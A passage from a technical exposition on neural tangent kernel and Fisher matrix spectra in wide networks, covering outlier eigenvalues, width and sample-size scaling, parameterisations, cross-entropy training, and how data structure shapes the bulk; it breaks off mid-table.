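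All of these networks had biases, so none was centred, even though tanh and the linear function are odd. The linear network isolates the effect of the biases, because its activation function adds no mean of its own. Its weights had σ² = 1 and its biases had a variance of 0.1. All of its backward overlaps are 1. The forward overlap of an example with itself is 1 at the input and rises by 0.1 in each hidden layer, while the overlap between two different examples rises from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2. In the standard parameterisation, which these networks used, the diagonal entries of Θ are then 1 + 1.1 + 1.2 = 3.3 times the width, and the others are 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 times the width. With 100 examples, the top eigenvalue is 33 times the width and the other 99 are 3 times the width, so even these weak biases produce an outlier eleven times as large as the other eigenvalues.

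Karakida and colleagues later tested ReLU networks without biases, where the positive mean of the activations is the only source of b, using as many examples as hidden units. They subtracted the output's average over the examples from the output, which removes the average gradient from every row of J. The theory predicts that the largest eigenvalue of F grows in proportion to the width without this subtraction, but it stayed of order 1 when they applied it.

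## Does the outlier grow with width or with the number of examples?

The answer depends on which matrix is studied and on the units of the parameters. In 2018 Karakida and colleagues derived that the largest eigenvalue of F, in the standard parameterisation, grows in proportion to the width M and, once there are many examples, hardly depends on their number N. In their later paper on pathological spectra, they derived that the largest eigenvalue of the NTK, Θ, in the NTK parameterisation, grows in proportion to N and does not depend on M. Both results are correct. The ratio of the outlier to the other non-zero eigenvalues is what matters for training, and in a sufficiently wide network this ratio depends on N.

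### Why the mean falls while the maximum rises

In the standard parameterisation, as the width M grows, the mean eigenvalue of F falls like 1/M, the mean squared eigenvalue stays of order 1, and the largest eigenvalue grows like M. We can see why from the one-hidden-layer ReLU network in the previous section, now with M inputs as well as M hidden units. In the standard parameterisation, its kernel has diagonal entries of 2M and off-diagonal entries of M/π, which are M/2 times the earlier values a = 4 and b = 2/π.

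When M = 1,000 and N = 100, F has about a million eigenvalues, one for each parameter. They add up to 2,000, the diagonal entry of Θ, so their mean is about 0.002. Only 100 are non-zero. The outlier is 335, and the other 99 are 16.8 each. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to about 140,000, so their mean is 0.14.

Doubling the width doubles all 100 non-zero eigenvalues and quadruples the number of parameters. The sum of the eigenvalues doubles, so their mean halves. The sum of their squares quadruples, so the mean square stays at 0.14. The outlier rises to 670 and the other 99 eigenvalues rise to 33.6, so the outlier is still 19.9 times as large as each of them.

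The mean therefore falls only because F gains zero eigenvalues faster than its non-zero ones grow. The 2018 proof by Karakida and colleagues includes the growth of the other eigenvalues, but they mainly compare the maximum with the mean over all P eigenvalues. From this they correctly conclude that the parameter space is nearly flat in most directions. They also show that at most order M of the roughly M² eigenvalues can exceed any fixed positive threshold. But gradient descent never moves along a direction where F has a zero eigenvalue, because every gradient of the squared loss is a combination of the rows of J. Training speed depends on the ratios between the non-zero eigenvalues, which extra width does not change when N is fixed.

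### The same network in the NTK parameterisation

In the NTK parameterisation, the factor of σ²/width in every product of two weight gradients cancels the width in the sums above. Going from F to Θ also removes a factor of 1/N. The two matrices and two parameterisations give four combinations, with the following orders of magnitude when N is large but the network is much wider still:

| Matrix | Parameterisation | Outlier | Other non-zero eigenvalues |
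|---|---|---|---|
| F | Standard | M | M/N |
| Θ | Standard | MN | M |
| F | NTK | 1 | 1/N |
| Θ | NTK | N | 1 |

In every row the outlier is larger by a factor of order N. For the ReLU network the exact ratio is (a + (N − 1)b)/(a − b), and the infinite-width formulas give these values:

| M | N | F, standard: outlier | F, standard: others | Θ, NTK: outlier | Θ, NTK: others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
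| 1,000 | 100 | 335 | 16.8 | 67.0 | 3.36 | 19.9 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 670 | 33.6 | 67.0 | 3.36 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 320 | 1.68 | 640 | 3.36 | 190 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 640 | 3.36 | 640 | 3.36 | 190 |

With ten times as many examples, the outlier of F barely moves and the other eigenvalues fall by a factor of ten. In Θ the others stay where they are and the outlier rises. (The two matrices agree in the last row only because M/2N happens to equal 1.)

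Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same two eigenvalues, a + (N − 1)b and a − b, for very deep networks of infinite width. For ReLU with its usual weight variance of 2/width, the ratio of the first to the second converges to (N + 3)/3 as the depth grows. For activation functions such as tanh, it converges to (N + 2)/2 if the weight and bias variances are exactly on the boundary between two regimes of signal propagation. They computed kernels for 12 and 20 examples with an activation function similar to tanh, and the ratios approached the predicted 7 and 11.

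To isolate the effect of N, Karakida and colleagues fixed the width at 1,000 and drew 400 random three-layer ReLU networks with two outputs and no biases. They computed the spectrum of Θ for increasing numbers of Gaussian inputs and divided the eigenvalues by N to make them comparable. As N increased, most of the scaled eigenvalues crowded towards zero and the largest separated from them. The recursions give a = 6 and b ≈ 1.37 for this network, so going from 100 to 1,000 examples should lower the scaled outlier only from 1.42 to 1.38, while the other scaled eigenvalues fall from 0.046 to 0.0046.

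Biases complicate the comparison because they make the ratio of the outlier to the other eigenvalues depend on the parameterisation. For the three-layer linear network of the previous section, with a bias variance of 0.1 and 100 examples, the ratio was 11 in the standard parameterisation, where the biases contribute almost nothing to the kernel of a wide network. In the NTK parameterisation, the biases and weights make comparable contributions, so the same network has a = 3.6 and b = 0.6, and the ratio is 21.

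In *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization*, Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020) conclude that, under the standard parameterisation, training the biases should matter less as networks get wider.

### If the number of inputs stays fixed

The calculations above let the input dimension M₀ grow with the hidden width, as Karakida and colleagues assume throughout. In practice the data determine M₀, so it usually stays the same as the hidden layers get wider.

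In the standard parameterisation, each layer's contribution to the kernel is proportional to the width of the layer below, so the first layer's contribution stays at the scale of M₀ while the others grow as the hidden layers widen. In the ReLU network the diagonal entries become M₀ + M, and the off-diagonal entries remain M/π. With 100 perpendicular inputs in 100 dimensions, the ratio rises with width, from 41.7 at M = 1,000 to 44.5 at M = 2,000, but only towards a limit of 47.7 as M goes to infinity. In that limit only the output weights affect the ratio, which agrees with the limit that *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) derives for the kernel divided by M in a network with one hidden layer. In the NTK parameterisation each layer has its own width factor, so the ratio remains 19.9 whatever M₀ is.

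A fixed input dimension also limits the number of uncorrelated inputs. Once N exceeds M₀, Θ no longer has just two different entries. Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, handle this case at infinite width, for arbitrary inputs of length 1. They write each kernel entry as a power series in the inner product of the two inputs,

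Θ(x, x′) = c₀ + c₁(xᵀx′) + c₂(xᵀx′)² + …

and prove that no coefficient is negative. The constant c₀ is the entry for perpendicular inputs, which is b, and the coefficients add up to the entry for an input with itself, which is a.

The constant term adds b to every entry of Θ, which is enough to make the largest eigenvalue at least Nb. The eigenvalues sum to Na, so the largest is at least a fraction b/a of the total, regardless of how many examples there are or how they correlate. In the bias-free ReLU example, this fraction is the 16% from the previous section. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and fairly strong biases, Murray and colleagues calculate that the largest eigenvalue accounts for at least about 44% of the total.

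The largest eigenvalue therefore grows in proportion to N even when the inputs are correlated, but the behaviour of the other eigenvalues does depend on the inputs being uncorrelated. The term c₁(xᵀx′) contributes up to M₀ eigenvalues whose sum is also proportional to N. If M₀ is fixed, some eigenvalues below the largest may also grow like N, and the gap between the first and the second need not widen. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the average a, so the condition number is at least Nb/a. The condition number may grow faster than N, because in a space of fixed dimension new examples fall ever closer to old ones. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) points out that this loss of separation can push the smallest eigenvalue towards zero.

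### Width and sample size growing together

If N grows in proportion to M, with M₀ again proportional to M, the outlier of F in the standard parameterisation is still of order M, but the other eigenvalues are of order M/N and so stop growing. When M and N both double from 1,000 to 2,000, the outlier rises from 320 to 638 under the formulas for the ReLU network, while the other eigenvalues stay at 1.68, so the ratio goes from 190 to 380. In this setting, outliers do dominate as the width grows, because the dataset grows too.

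The figure of 1.68 comes from the infinite-width kernel, however, and the deviations of a finite network from that kernel are no longer negligible when N is as large as M. In their paper on normalisation, Karakida and colleagues bounded the second eigenvalue with the deviations included. Their argument works with Θ/N in place of F and removes the outlier's component from it. The N diagonal entries that remain are of order M/N, which is now of order 1, so their squares add up to order M. Each of the N² entries also deviates from its infinite-width value by about √M/N, and the squares of these deviations add up to order M as well. For a symmetric matrix the squared entries and the squared eigenvalues have the same sum, so no remaining eigenvalue can exceed order √M. (With several outputs, there is one outlier per output to remove first.)

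This is a worst case that would occur only if a single eigenvalue accounted for a fixed share of the whole sum. The simulations suggest much milder behaviour. With N = M and the outliers removed, Karakida and colleagues found that the entire spectrum of Θ in the NTK parameterisation converged to a fixed distribution as the width increased.

The √M bound on the second eigenvalue also assumes that the backward pass uses a fresh copy of the weights. Without this assumption, if the backward overlaps deviate from their limits by order 1/M^q, with 0 < q ≤ ½, the bound becomes order M^(1−q), which is still below the outlier's order M. Karakida and colleagues cite a proof that q is at least ¼ for ReLU networks, and they measured a rate of 1/√M, which corresponds to q = ½.

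The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second also depends on whether the width or N goes to infinity first. If the width does, the ratio is (a + (N − 1)b)/(a − b), which increases with N without limit. If N goes to infinity at fixed width, F converges to its average over the full input distribution, which is a fixed matrix. The ratio then stops growing, and only a wider network can raise it further. When N is much larger than M, the same sum-of-squares argument limits the second eigenvalue to order √M, so the ratio grows at least like √M. The ratio therefore depends on N alone only when the network is wide compared with the size of its dataset.

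### What "pathological" means

Karakida and colleagues use "pathological" in two senses. In the normalisation paper, they call the largest eigenvalue of F "pathological sharpness" because it grows in proportion to the width. This growth depends on the units of the parameters, and in the NTK parameterisation the same eigenvalue does not grow with width. In the later paper, they call a spectrum pathological if a few eigenvalues become large outliers, depending on the width or the sample size, while the others are much smaller. This second sense describes the spectrum's shape rather than the size of its largest eigenvalue, and the spectrum keeps that shape in the NTK parameterisation.

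The largest eigenvalue of a spectrum can be far above the mean without being an outlier. In a centred network with N fixed, b is zero and the N non-zero eigenvalues of F are all equal at leading order. Their common value grows like M, while the mean over all parameters falls like 1/M. The contrast between the mean and the maximum is as large as in the ReLU network, but no eigenvalue stands apart from the other non-zero ones. To detect an outlier, we therefore have to compare the non-zero eigenvalues with each other.

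### What a learning rate proportional to 1/M can absorb

In the bias-free ReLU network with M₀ = M, the kernel in the standard parameterisation is M/2 times the kernel in the NTK parameterisation. The learning rate and the kernel enter the error equation only as a product, so a learning rate of 2η/M in the standard parameterisation gives the outputs the same initial motion as η in the NTK parameterisation. The factor 1/M cancels the outlier's growth with width.

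An experiment by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained ReLU networks with fully connected layers of up to 4,096 units and convolutional layers of up to 512 channels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard parameterisation, they divided the learning rate by the largest layer width. After a search over learning rates, networks performed similarly in the two parameterisations.

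A single learning rate cannot reproduce the separate factors that the NTK parameterisation gives to each layer and to the biases. For example, if M₀ is fixed, a rate proportional to 1/M makes the first layer's contribution to the kernel vanish as the network widens. To avoid this, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues propose starting from a finite network and multiplying all its hidden widths by a common factor s, with a factor of 1/√s inside the network. As s goes to infinity, the kernel stays finite, and the layers and biases keep the relative contributions they had in the original network.

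A single learning rate multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same number, so it can't change the ratios between them. Suppose we set it to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of F, which is half the critical learning rate. In the idealised ReLU network with 100 examples, gradient descent on the linearised network removes the error along the constant vector in one step and halves the remaining error in about 13 steps. With 1,000 examples, halving the remaining error takes about 130 steps. Both step counts are the same at widths of 1,000 and 2,000.

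## What changes with several outputs and a classification loss?

A classifier usually has one output per class and trains on cross-entropy loss instead of squared loss. Under squared loss, extra outputs multiply the number of outliers but don't change their size. Cross-entropy removes one outlier, spreads the others apart, and shrinks them as the network becomes more confident.

### One outlier per output

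With C outputs, Θ consists of C² blocks, one for each pair of outputs. In an infinitely wide network, each output has the same kernel and the blocks that link different outputs are zero. Different outputs have separate output weights, so their gradients overlap only in the hidden weights, where each gradient passes back through its own row of output weights. These rows are independent with mean zero, so the products of the two gradients cancel on average and leave only deviations of order 1/√M.

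Every eigenvalue of the one-output kernel therefore appears C times. With ten outputs and 1,000 examples, the ReLU network of the previous sections has ten outliers of 640 and 9,990 eigenvalues of 3.36. In output space, the outliers' eigenvectors are constant on one output and zero on the others. In parameter space, they are the average gradients ḡₖ, one for each output k.

At finite width, the deviations make the C outliers slightly unequal. Karakida and colleagues pooled the eigenvalues of F from 100 random tanh networks of width 200 with ten outputs and 100 examples. The histogram had two separate groups, and the upper group consisted of exactly the ten largest eigenvalues of each network.

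### Approximating the full kernel with a single output

The full kernel for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and ten classes, needs over 1.8 terabytes of memory, so many researchers compute an N-by-N kernel for a single output instead. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, justified a version of this shortcut. They added up the C outputs, divided by √C and took the kernel of the result. At initialisation the scaled sum has the same distribution as any one output, because a sum of C independent Gaussian weight vectors divided by √C has the same distribution as each of them.

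They proved that, for a ReLU network at initialisation in the standard parameterisation, the relative error in the largest eigenvalue is at most of order 1/√M. The theorem concerns the C-by-C block for one fixed pair of inputs, but the outlier belongs to the kernel of a whole dataset, for which their evidence is experimental. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the largest eigenvalues of the two kernels became closer as fully connected, convolutional and residual networks got wider. The smallest eigenvalues showed a similar trend, for which they had no proof.

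The approximation does not require the kernel's blocks between different outputs to be negligible. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the kernels of most practical networks were far from block-diagonal.

### The Fisher matrix with softmax

The softmax function turns the outputs of a classifier, known as logits, into probabilities:

gₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log g for the correct class. To find the Fisher matrix, we treat the network as a model that draws class k with probability gₖ. The gradient of log gₖ is ∇fₖ − Σⱼ gⱼ∇fⱼ. Multiplying this vector by its own transpose and averaging over the classes and the examples gives

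F_cross = JᵀQJ / N,  Qₙ(k, k′) = gₖδₖₖ′ − gₖgₖ′

where δₖₖ′ is 1 if k = k′ and 0 otherwise. The matrix Q has one C-by-C block Qₙ for each example, computed from that example's probabilities, and zeros elsewhere. Replacing Q with the identity gives back F. As a metric, F_cross measures a parameter step by how much it changes the square roots of the probabilities: dθᵀF_cross dθ is four times the average squared change.

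Two properties of Qₙ matter for the outliers. Its eigenvalues are at most ½ (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*), so each eigenvalue of F_cross is at most half the corresponding eigenvalue of F. Each row of Qₙ also sums to zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The vector of C ones is therefore an eigenvector of every Qₙ with eigenvalue zero.

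### Why the outliers spread apart

Each example's gradient has a part that all examples share, with squared length b, and an individual part with squared length a − b. With several outputs, each output has its own shared part, and these parts are perpendicular to one another. In F_cross, the shared parts contribute eigenvalues equal to b times those of Q̄, the average of Qₙ over the examples. The individual parts can raise each of these eigenvalues by at most (a − b)/(2N). In the NTK parameterisation, the outliers of F_cross therefore approach b times the non-zero eigenvalues of Q̄ as N grows. In the standard parameterisation, both contributions are larger by a factor of order M, so the outliers still grow in proportion to the width.

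Suppose that the ReLU network has three outputs and 1,000 examples, and that it assigns the same three probabilities to every example. In the NTK parameterisation, the infinite-width formulas give these eigenvalues:

| Loss and probabilities | Outliers | Largest of the other eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.640, 0.640, 0.640 | 0.0034 |
| Cross-entropy: ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.213, 0.213 | 0.0011 |
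| Cross-entropy: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.261, 0.085 | 0.0014 |
| Cross-entropy: 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.086, 0.032 | 0.0005 |

Unequal probabilities separate the remaining outliers, which would otherwise be equal. Karakida and colleagues gave the same explanation for the spread. In their random tanh networks with ten outputs, width 1,000 and 100 examples, the ten largest eigenvalues of F_cross were widely dispersed, as were the eigenvalues of Q.

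They bounded the largest outlier but did not derive the position of each one. The largest is at least F's outlier multiplied by the largest diagonal entry of Q̄, which is the average of gₖ(1 − gₖ) for the class where that average is largest. It is at most the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. In the third row of the table, these bounds are about 0.15 and 0.28, and the largest eigenvalue is 0.26. Their simulations with tanh, ReLU and linear networks agreed with the theory at large widths.

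They also state that F_cross has C eigenvalues of order M, which they expect to become outliers. But because Q̄ has a zero eigenvalue, only C − 1 separate from the rest as N grows. In their proof, they look for the r-th eigenvector among the combinations of average gradients that are perpendicular to the first r − 1 eigenvectors. They then use a single average gradient as the candidate, which need not be perpendicular to those eigenvectors. For a fixed number of examples, the C eigenvalues are still of order M, because all the non-zero eigenvalues grow with the width in the standard parameterisation, but the C-th does not separate from the rest.

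Mohamadi and colleagues use the sum of the logits, which is the direction in output space that softmax ignores. This is harmless at initialisation, because every direction has the same kernel on average. After training with cross-entropy, the sum may no longer be typical of the differences between logits, and only those differences affect the loss.

### Outliers in trained classifiers

Researchers counted outliers in trained networks before there was a theory for softmax. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) trained small ReLU networks on data drawn from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters, with one class per cluster. In each case, the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a visible gap equalled the number of classes. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirmed the pattern of a bulk and outliers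 in full-sized image classifiers. It also split the Hessian into F_cross and a term involving the outputs' second derivatives, and found no outliers in the second-derivative term, which supports using F_cross to study the outliers.

The match in number is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because in the experiment with clusters the number of output units rose along with the number of clusters. Sagun and colleagues had expected about one outlier per class because examples of the same class should have similar gradients. The theory for random networks gives nearly the same number because it has one shared gradient per output unit. Its inputs are uncorrelated, so they have no classes, and the labels do not appear in F_cross either.

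Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, tracked which of these explanations applies as training proceeds. F_cross averages products of weighted logit gradients without subtracting their means, and Papyan traced the outliers to these means. He averaged the gradients over the examples for each combination of true class and output unit, giving C² mean vectors. Early in training, these vectors clustered by output unit, as the random-network theory implies. Later they clustered by true class. In two standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the change came around the 18th pass through the data for ResNet50 and around the 10th for VGG16. The random-network theory therefore describes the start of training, and the outliers measured at the end have a different origin, even though there are about as many of them.

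The spectra of trained networks also have more structure than the theory produces. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, described a typical spectrum with one isolated top eigenvalue, C − 1 outliers below it, a smaller group of C(C − 1) eigenvalues, and the main bulk. He attributed the top eigenvalue to the overall mean gradient, the C − 1 outliers to differences between the classes, and the smaller group to differences between the outputs within a class. To test this, he subtracted the matrix responsible for each feature, and that feature disappeared from the spectrum. A network with uncorrelated inputs cannot produce the group of C(C − 1) eigenvalues, because no two examples are more alike than any others.

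The non-zero mean of the activations still matters after training. *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu et al., 2020) approximates the Hessian of a single layer by combining two smaller matrices. The first describes how the loss curves as the layer's outputs change, and the second contains the average products of the layer's inputs. The positive mean of ReLU activations gives the second matrix one very large eigenvalue, as in linear regression. For two-layer networks with random weights and random data, the paper proves that the first matrix has a rank of approximately C − 1. The combined matrix therefore has C − 1 large eigenvalues, the same number as in the infinite-width calculation.

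The sizes of the outliers are harder to compare. In a trained ResNet-50, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) measured eight clear outliers, from 20.5 to 828.6, and a median bulk eigenvalue of 0.0134. The large spread is consistent with unequal probabilities, but unequal class means could also cause it. Sagun and colleagues found that enlarging a network scaled the bulk but left the large eigenvalues unchanged, whereas random-network theory predicts that they grow with width in the standard parameterisation. The finding and the prediction need not conflict, because Q̄ depends on how confident each network is by the end of training. But the theory at initialisation cannot predict the measured sizes on its own.

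Garrod and Keating (2024), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, analyse the end of training instead. In their simplified model, the features of all examples in a class collapse to the class mean, and these means determine the outliers and their eigenvectors. These vectors were not eigenvectors at initialisation but became eigenvectors early in training.

### Training a wide network with cross-entropy

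When Θ is constant, the logits obey

df/dt = (η/N) Θ(y − g)

where y contains a 1 for the correct class of each example and 0 for the others. The equation has the same kernel as under squared loss, but it is no longer linear because g depends on f through softmax. The probabilities obey dg/dt = (η/N) QΘ(y − g), so their rate of change also depends on Q, which changes even if Θ does not.

Karakida and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks of width 2,000 with two outputs on 100 Gaussian inputs, with labels from a random network of the same architecture. The training loss, averaged over five random seeds, closely followed the numerical solution of the equation. The largest eigenvalue of F stayed at its initial value, while that of F_cross fell towards zero. It remained within the theoretical bounds, which they recomputed from the current probabilities.

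With two classes, the only non-zero eigenvalue of Qₙ is 2g₁g₂. It is 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability and about 0.02 when it gives one class a probability of 99%. If every example moves from the first case to the second while the Jacobian stays the same, the outlier of F_cross shrinks by a factor of about 25.

This makes it difficult to state a critical learning rate, the step size above which gradient descent diverges. For squared loss in the lazy regime, where the parameters move so little that Θ stays almost constant, the critical rate is 2/λmax(F) throughout training. Replacing F with the current F_cross gives a limit that rises by a factor of 25 in the example and grows without bound as the fit becomes perfect. The curvature of the linearised network's loss never exceeds λmax(F)/2, so any fixed rate below 4/λmax(F) lowers that loss at every step. But a higher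 rate need not cause divergence. Under squared loss, an overshoot enlarges the error and therefore the next step. With cross-entropy, this growth is limited because no entry of y − g can exceed 1 in size, however far the logits have moved.

### When the kernel stays constant under cross-entropy

The experiment above stopped after a finite time. With labels that give one class probability 1, the cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the logits go to infinity, so the outputs never converge to finite values. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that, for two classes, the kernel then cannot stay close to its infinite-width limit for all time. At some point in training, at least one entry differs from its limit by λmin/(2N²) or more, where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on the training set. This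 bound does not depend on the width.

The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above a positive constant, and every training error would shrink to zero. The logits would then grow without bound. But in a network of finite width, unbounded logits require unbounded parameters, which would make the kernel's entries unbounded too.

A bias-free network with one hidden ReLU layer and one logit shows how the width enters. Let uⱼ be the value of hidden unit j before ReLU, and aⱼ its output weight. In the NTK parameterisation with σ² = 1 and inputs of squared length M₀,

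f = (1/√M) Σⱼ aⱼφ(uⱼ)

Θ(x, x) = (1/M) Σⱼ [φ(uⱼ)² + aⱼ²φ′(uⱼ)²] ≥ (2/M) Σⱼ |aⱼφ(uⱼ)| ≥ 2|f(x)|/√M

The kernel entry starts near 1, so it must have changed by the time |f| exceeds √M/2, which is 50 at a width of 10,000. With a constant kernel, a logit grows only like the logarithm of the training time, because the error shrinks exponentially as the logit grows. A wide network can therefore follow the constant-kernel equation for a long time before |f| reaches this threshold, although the kernel may change earlier for other reasons. The kernel stays constant if the width goes to infinity at a fixed training time, but not if the training time goes to infinity at a fixed width.

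Yu and colleagues trained a network of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits. The three kernel entries they tracked kept growing over 100,000 passes through the data. They do not claim to have proved that the kernel goes to infinity, because that step in their argument relies on an assumption they later refute.

The divergence comes from the infinite logits, and Plenk and colleagues give two ways to prevent them. One is to add a penalty (ρ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ contains the initial parameters and ρ is any positive constant. The other is to use targets that give every class a positive probability, as label smoothing does by moving a little probability from the correct class to the others. With two classes and targets of 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of log 9 (about 2.2) between the logits minimizes the loss.

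Under either condition, a sufficiently wide network with smooth activation functions stays close to its linear approximation for all time. The gap is at most of order (log M)ᶜ′/√M, where c′ depends on the architecture. The first step of the proof for the penalty is that the second derivatives of the outputs shrink as the width grows, so at large enough width the penalised loss has curvature of at least ρ/2 in every direction. The gradient then decays exponentially, which limits how far the parameters travel. Within that distance, the Jacobian of a wide network hardly changes.

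The zero eigenvalue of Qₙ reappears in the proof for positive targets, because the loss has no curvature when all the logits rise by the same amount. Plenk and colleagues avoid it either by fixing one logit at zero or by comparing the logits after subtracting their mean, which is enough because softmax does not depend on the mean. Their result concerns the kernel of the logits, Θ. The kernel of the probabilities is QΘQ, which changes during training even when Θ is constant.

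The penalty must pull the parameters towards their initial values, because ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. In the infinite-width limit, training to convergence with weight decay also shrinks the outputs to zero.

In experiments by Plenk and colleagues on the same MNIST task, the penalty kept the kernel closer to its starting value than label smoothing did. With ordinary labels, the kernel diverged, as before. With label smoothing, it stabilized, but only after moving noticeably. With the penalty at ρ = 0.01, it remained almost constant, even in a fairly narrow network. Plenk and colleagues had expected label smoothing to need more width, because the width their theorem requires rises steeply as the smallest target probability falls.

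## How do depth and data shape the rest of the spectrum?

When the inputs are uncorrelated and the width is infinite, all the eigenvalues below the outlier are equal. Correlations between inputs in real data make these eigenvalues unequal, so that some become further outliers and others move towards zero. Depth also affects the eigenvalues, because each layer raises or lowers the correlation between two inputs.

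### Random inputs

Take the earlier ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, in the NTK parameterisation. At infinite width, a kernel entry depends on the two inputs only through their correlation ρ = xᵀx′/M₀. The recursions give

Θ(ρ) = 2ρ + (4/π)ρ arcsin ρ + (2/π)√(1 − ρ²) = 2/π + 2ρ + (3/π)ρ² + …

This equals 4 at ρ = 1 and 2/π at ρ = 0, as before.

If the M₀ components of each input are independent and random, two different inputs have a correlation of about 1/√M₀. Off the diagonal, ρ² is then only about 1/M₀. When N is comparable to M₀, the terms from ρ² onwards hardly affect the eigenvalues. On the diagonal, however, ρ is 1 and every term counts. The terms add up to 4, of which the first two supply only 2.64, so a multiple of the identity has to make up the difference:

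Θ ≈ (2/π) 11ᵀ + (2/M₀) XXᵀ + 1.36 I

Here X has one input per row. El Karoui proved in 2010 that a broad class of kernel matrices can be linearised in this way.

The first term produces the outlier, and the other two produce the bulk. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ/M₀ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the same law that Le Cun and colleagues found for linear regression. They run from (1 − √(N/M₀))² to (1 + √(N/M₀))², so with N = M₀ they run from 0 to 4 and the bulk of Θ runs from 1.36 to 9.36. For 1,000 examples, the approximation gives:

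| Input dimension M₀ | Outlier | Bulk | Outlier divided by smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 640 | 3.36 | 190 |
| 4,000 | 640 | 1.86 to 5.86 | 344 |
| 1,000 | 641 | 1.36 to 9.36 | 470 |

The outlier barely moves and the average of the bulk stays at 3.36, but the spread of the bulk raises the condition number from 190 to 470. When there are more examples than dimensions, XXᵀ also has zero eigenvalues. For N = 4,000 and M₀ = 1,000, about three quarters of the eigenvalues of Θ lie near 1.36, and the rest of the bulk runs from 3.36 to 19.36.

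### Clustered and low-rank data

Random inputs have no structure, so the bulk stays in one piece. Suppose instead that 1,000 inputs form ten clusters of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. The kernel entry is 1.88 for two inputs in the same cluster and 0.64 for two inputs in different clusters. Θ then has three distinct eigenvalues:

- 764, for the constant vector
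- 127, for the nine independent patterns that are constant on each cluster and sum to zero
- 2.1, for the 990 patterns that sum to zero within every cluster

The nine middle eigenvalues are outliers too. They roughly double if we double the size of every cluster, while the 2.1 does not change. These eigenvalues do not depend on the labels, so a random network can have one outlier per cluster before training.

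Murray and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They define the effective rank of a matrix as the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest one, so a low effective rank means that a few eigenvalues account for most of the sum. They subtract the constant term c₀11ᵀ from the kernel and prove that the effective rank of the remainder is at most a fixed multiple of that of XXᵀ. They put the multiple at roughly 1.3 for ReLU, but the coefficients in their table give 1.68, as does the formula for Θ(ρ) above. They also prove a similar bound, with an unspecified constant, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of finite width at least proportional to N.

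They also compared photographs of objects, from the Caltech101 dataset, with Gaussian noise that had equal variance in every direction. They computed kernels on 200 inputs for networks of width 500 and depths 2 and 5, randomly initialised with PyTorch's defaults. On both datasets, every kernel had one dominant eigenvalue. The remaining eigenvalues fell gradually for the Gaussian inputs and much more steeply for the photographs, whose own covariance matrix has a few large eigenvalues. The networks were the same, so this difference must come from the data.

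The size of a cluster also affects the spectrum. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) connect this to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a property that predicts the labels in the training set but not elsewhere. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the training images of waterbirds have water in the background, so a network can do well by using the background.

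Their theory covers linear networks, whose infinite-width kernel is proportional to xᵀx′. The data come from Gaussian clusters, where cluster k has mean μₖ and contains a share pₖ of the examples. If the cluster means are perpendicular, the eigenvalue for the direction of μₖ is v + pₖ‖μₖ‖², where v is the average variance within the clusters. If the means also have equal length, a cluster with 95% of the data adds 19 times as much to its eigenvalue as a cluster with 5%. Training therefore fits the large cluster's pattern first.

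The large cluster keeps more influence even after training converges. Under squared loss, the weight along μₖ converges to a magnitude of pₖ‖μₖ‖/(v + pₖ‖μₖ‖²). If v is zero, this is 1/‖μₖ‖ and the size of the cluster doesn't matter. With means of length 1 and v = 0.1, the weight is 0.90 for the cluster with 95% of the data and 0.33 for the one with 5%. Lim and colleagues conclude that a remedy for shortcuts must account for the variance within clusters.

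Their evidence for non-linear networks is only experimental. In a two-layer convolutional ReLU network, they mapped which pixels influenced the part of the output along each eigenvector. For the largest eigenvalues, these were background pixels in Waterbirds and, in a modified version of MNIST, pixels in a small patch they had added to the corner of the image. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, shortcut labels aligned better with the top eigenvectors than the correct labels did, even though the shortcut labels predicted the correct labels less well than the intended features did.

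### Inputs on a sphere

If the input dimension is fixed and N grows, the spectrum no longer separates clearly into outliers and a bulk. The simplest case is inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The eigenvectors then approach spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. Each harmonic has a frequency k, and harmonics with the same k share an eigenvalue.

For the ReLU network and the ordinary sphere in three dimensions, we can compute the eigenvalues by integrating Θ(ρ) against Legendre polynomials:

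| Frequency k | Number of harmonics | Eigenvalue of Θ for large N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | N |
| 1 | 3 | 0.667 N |
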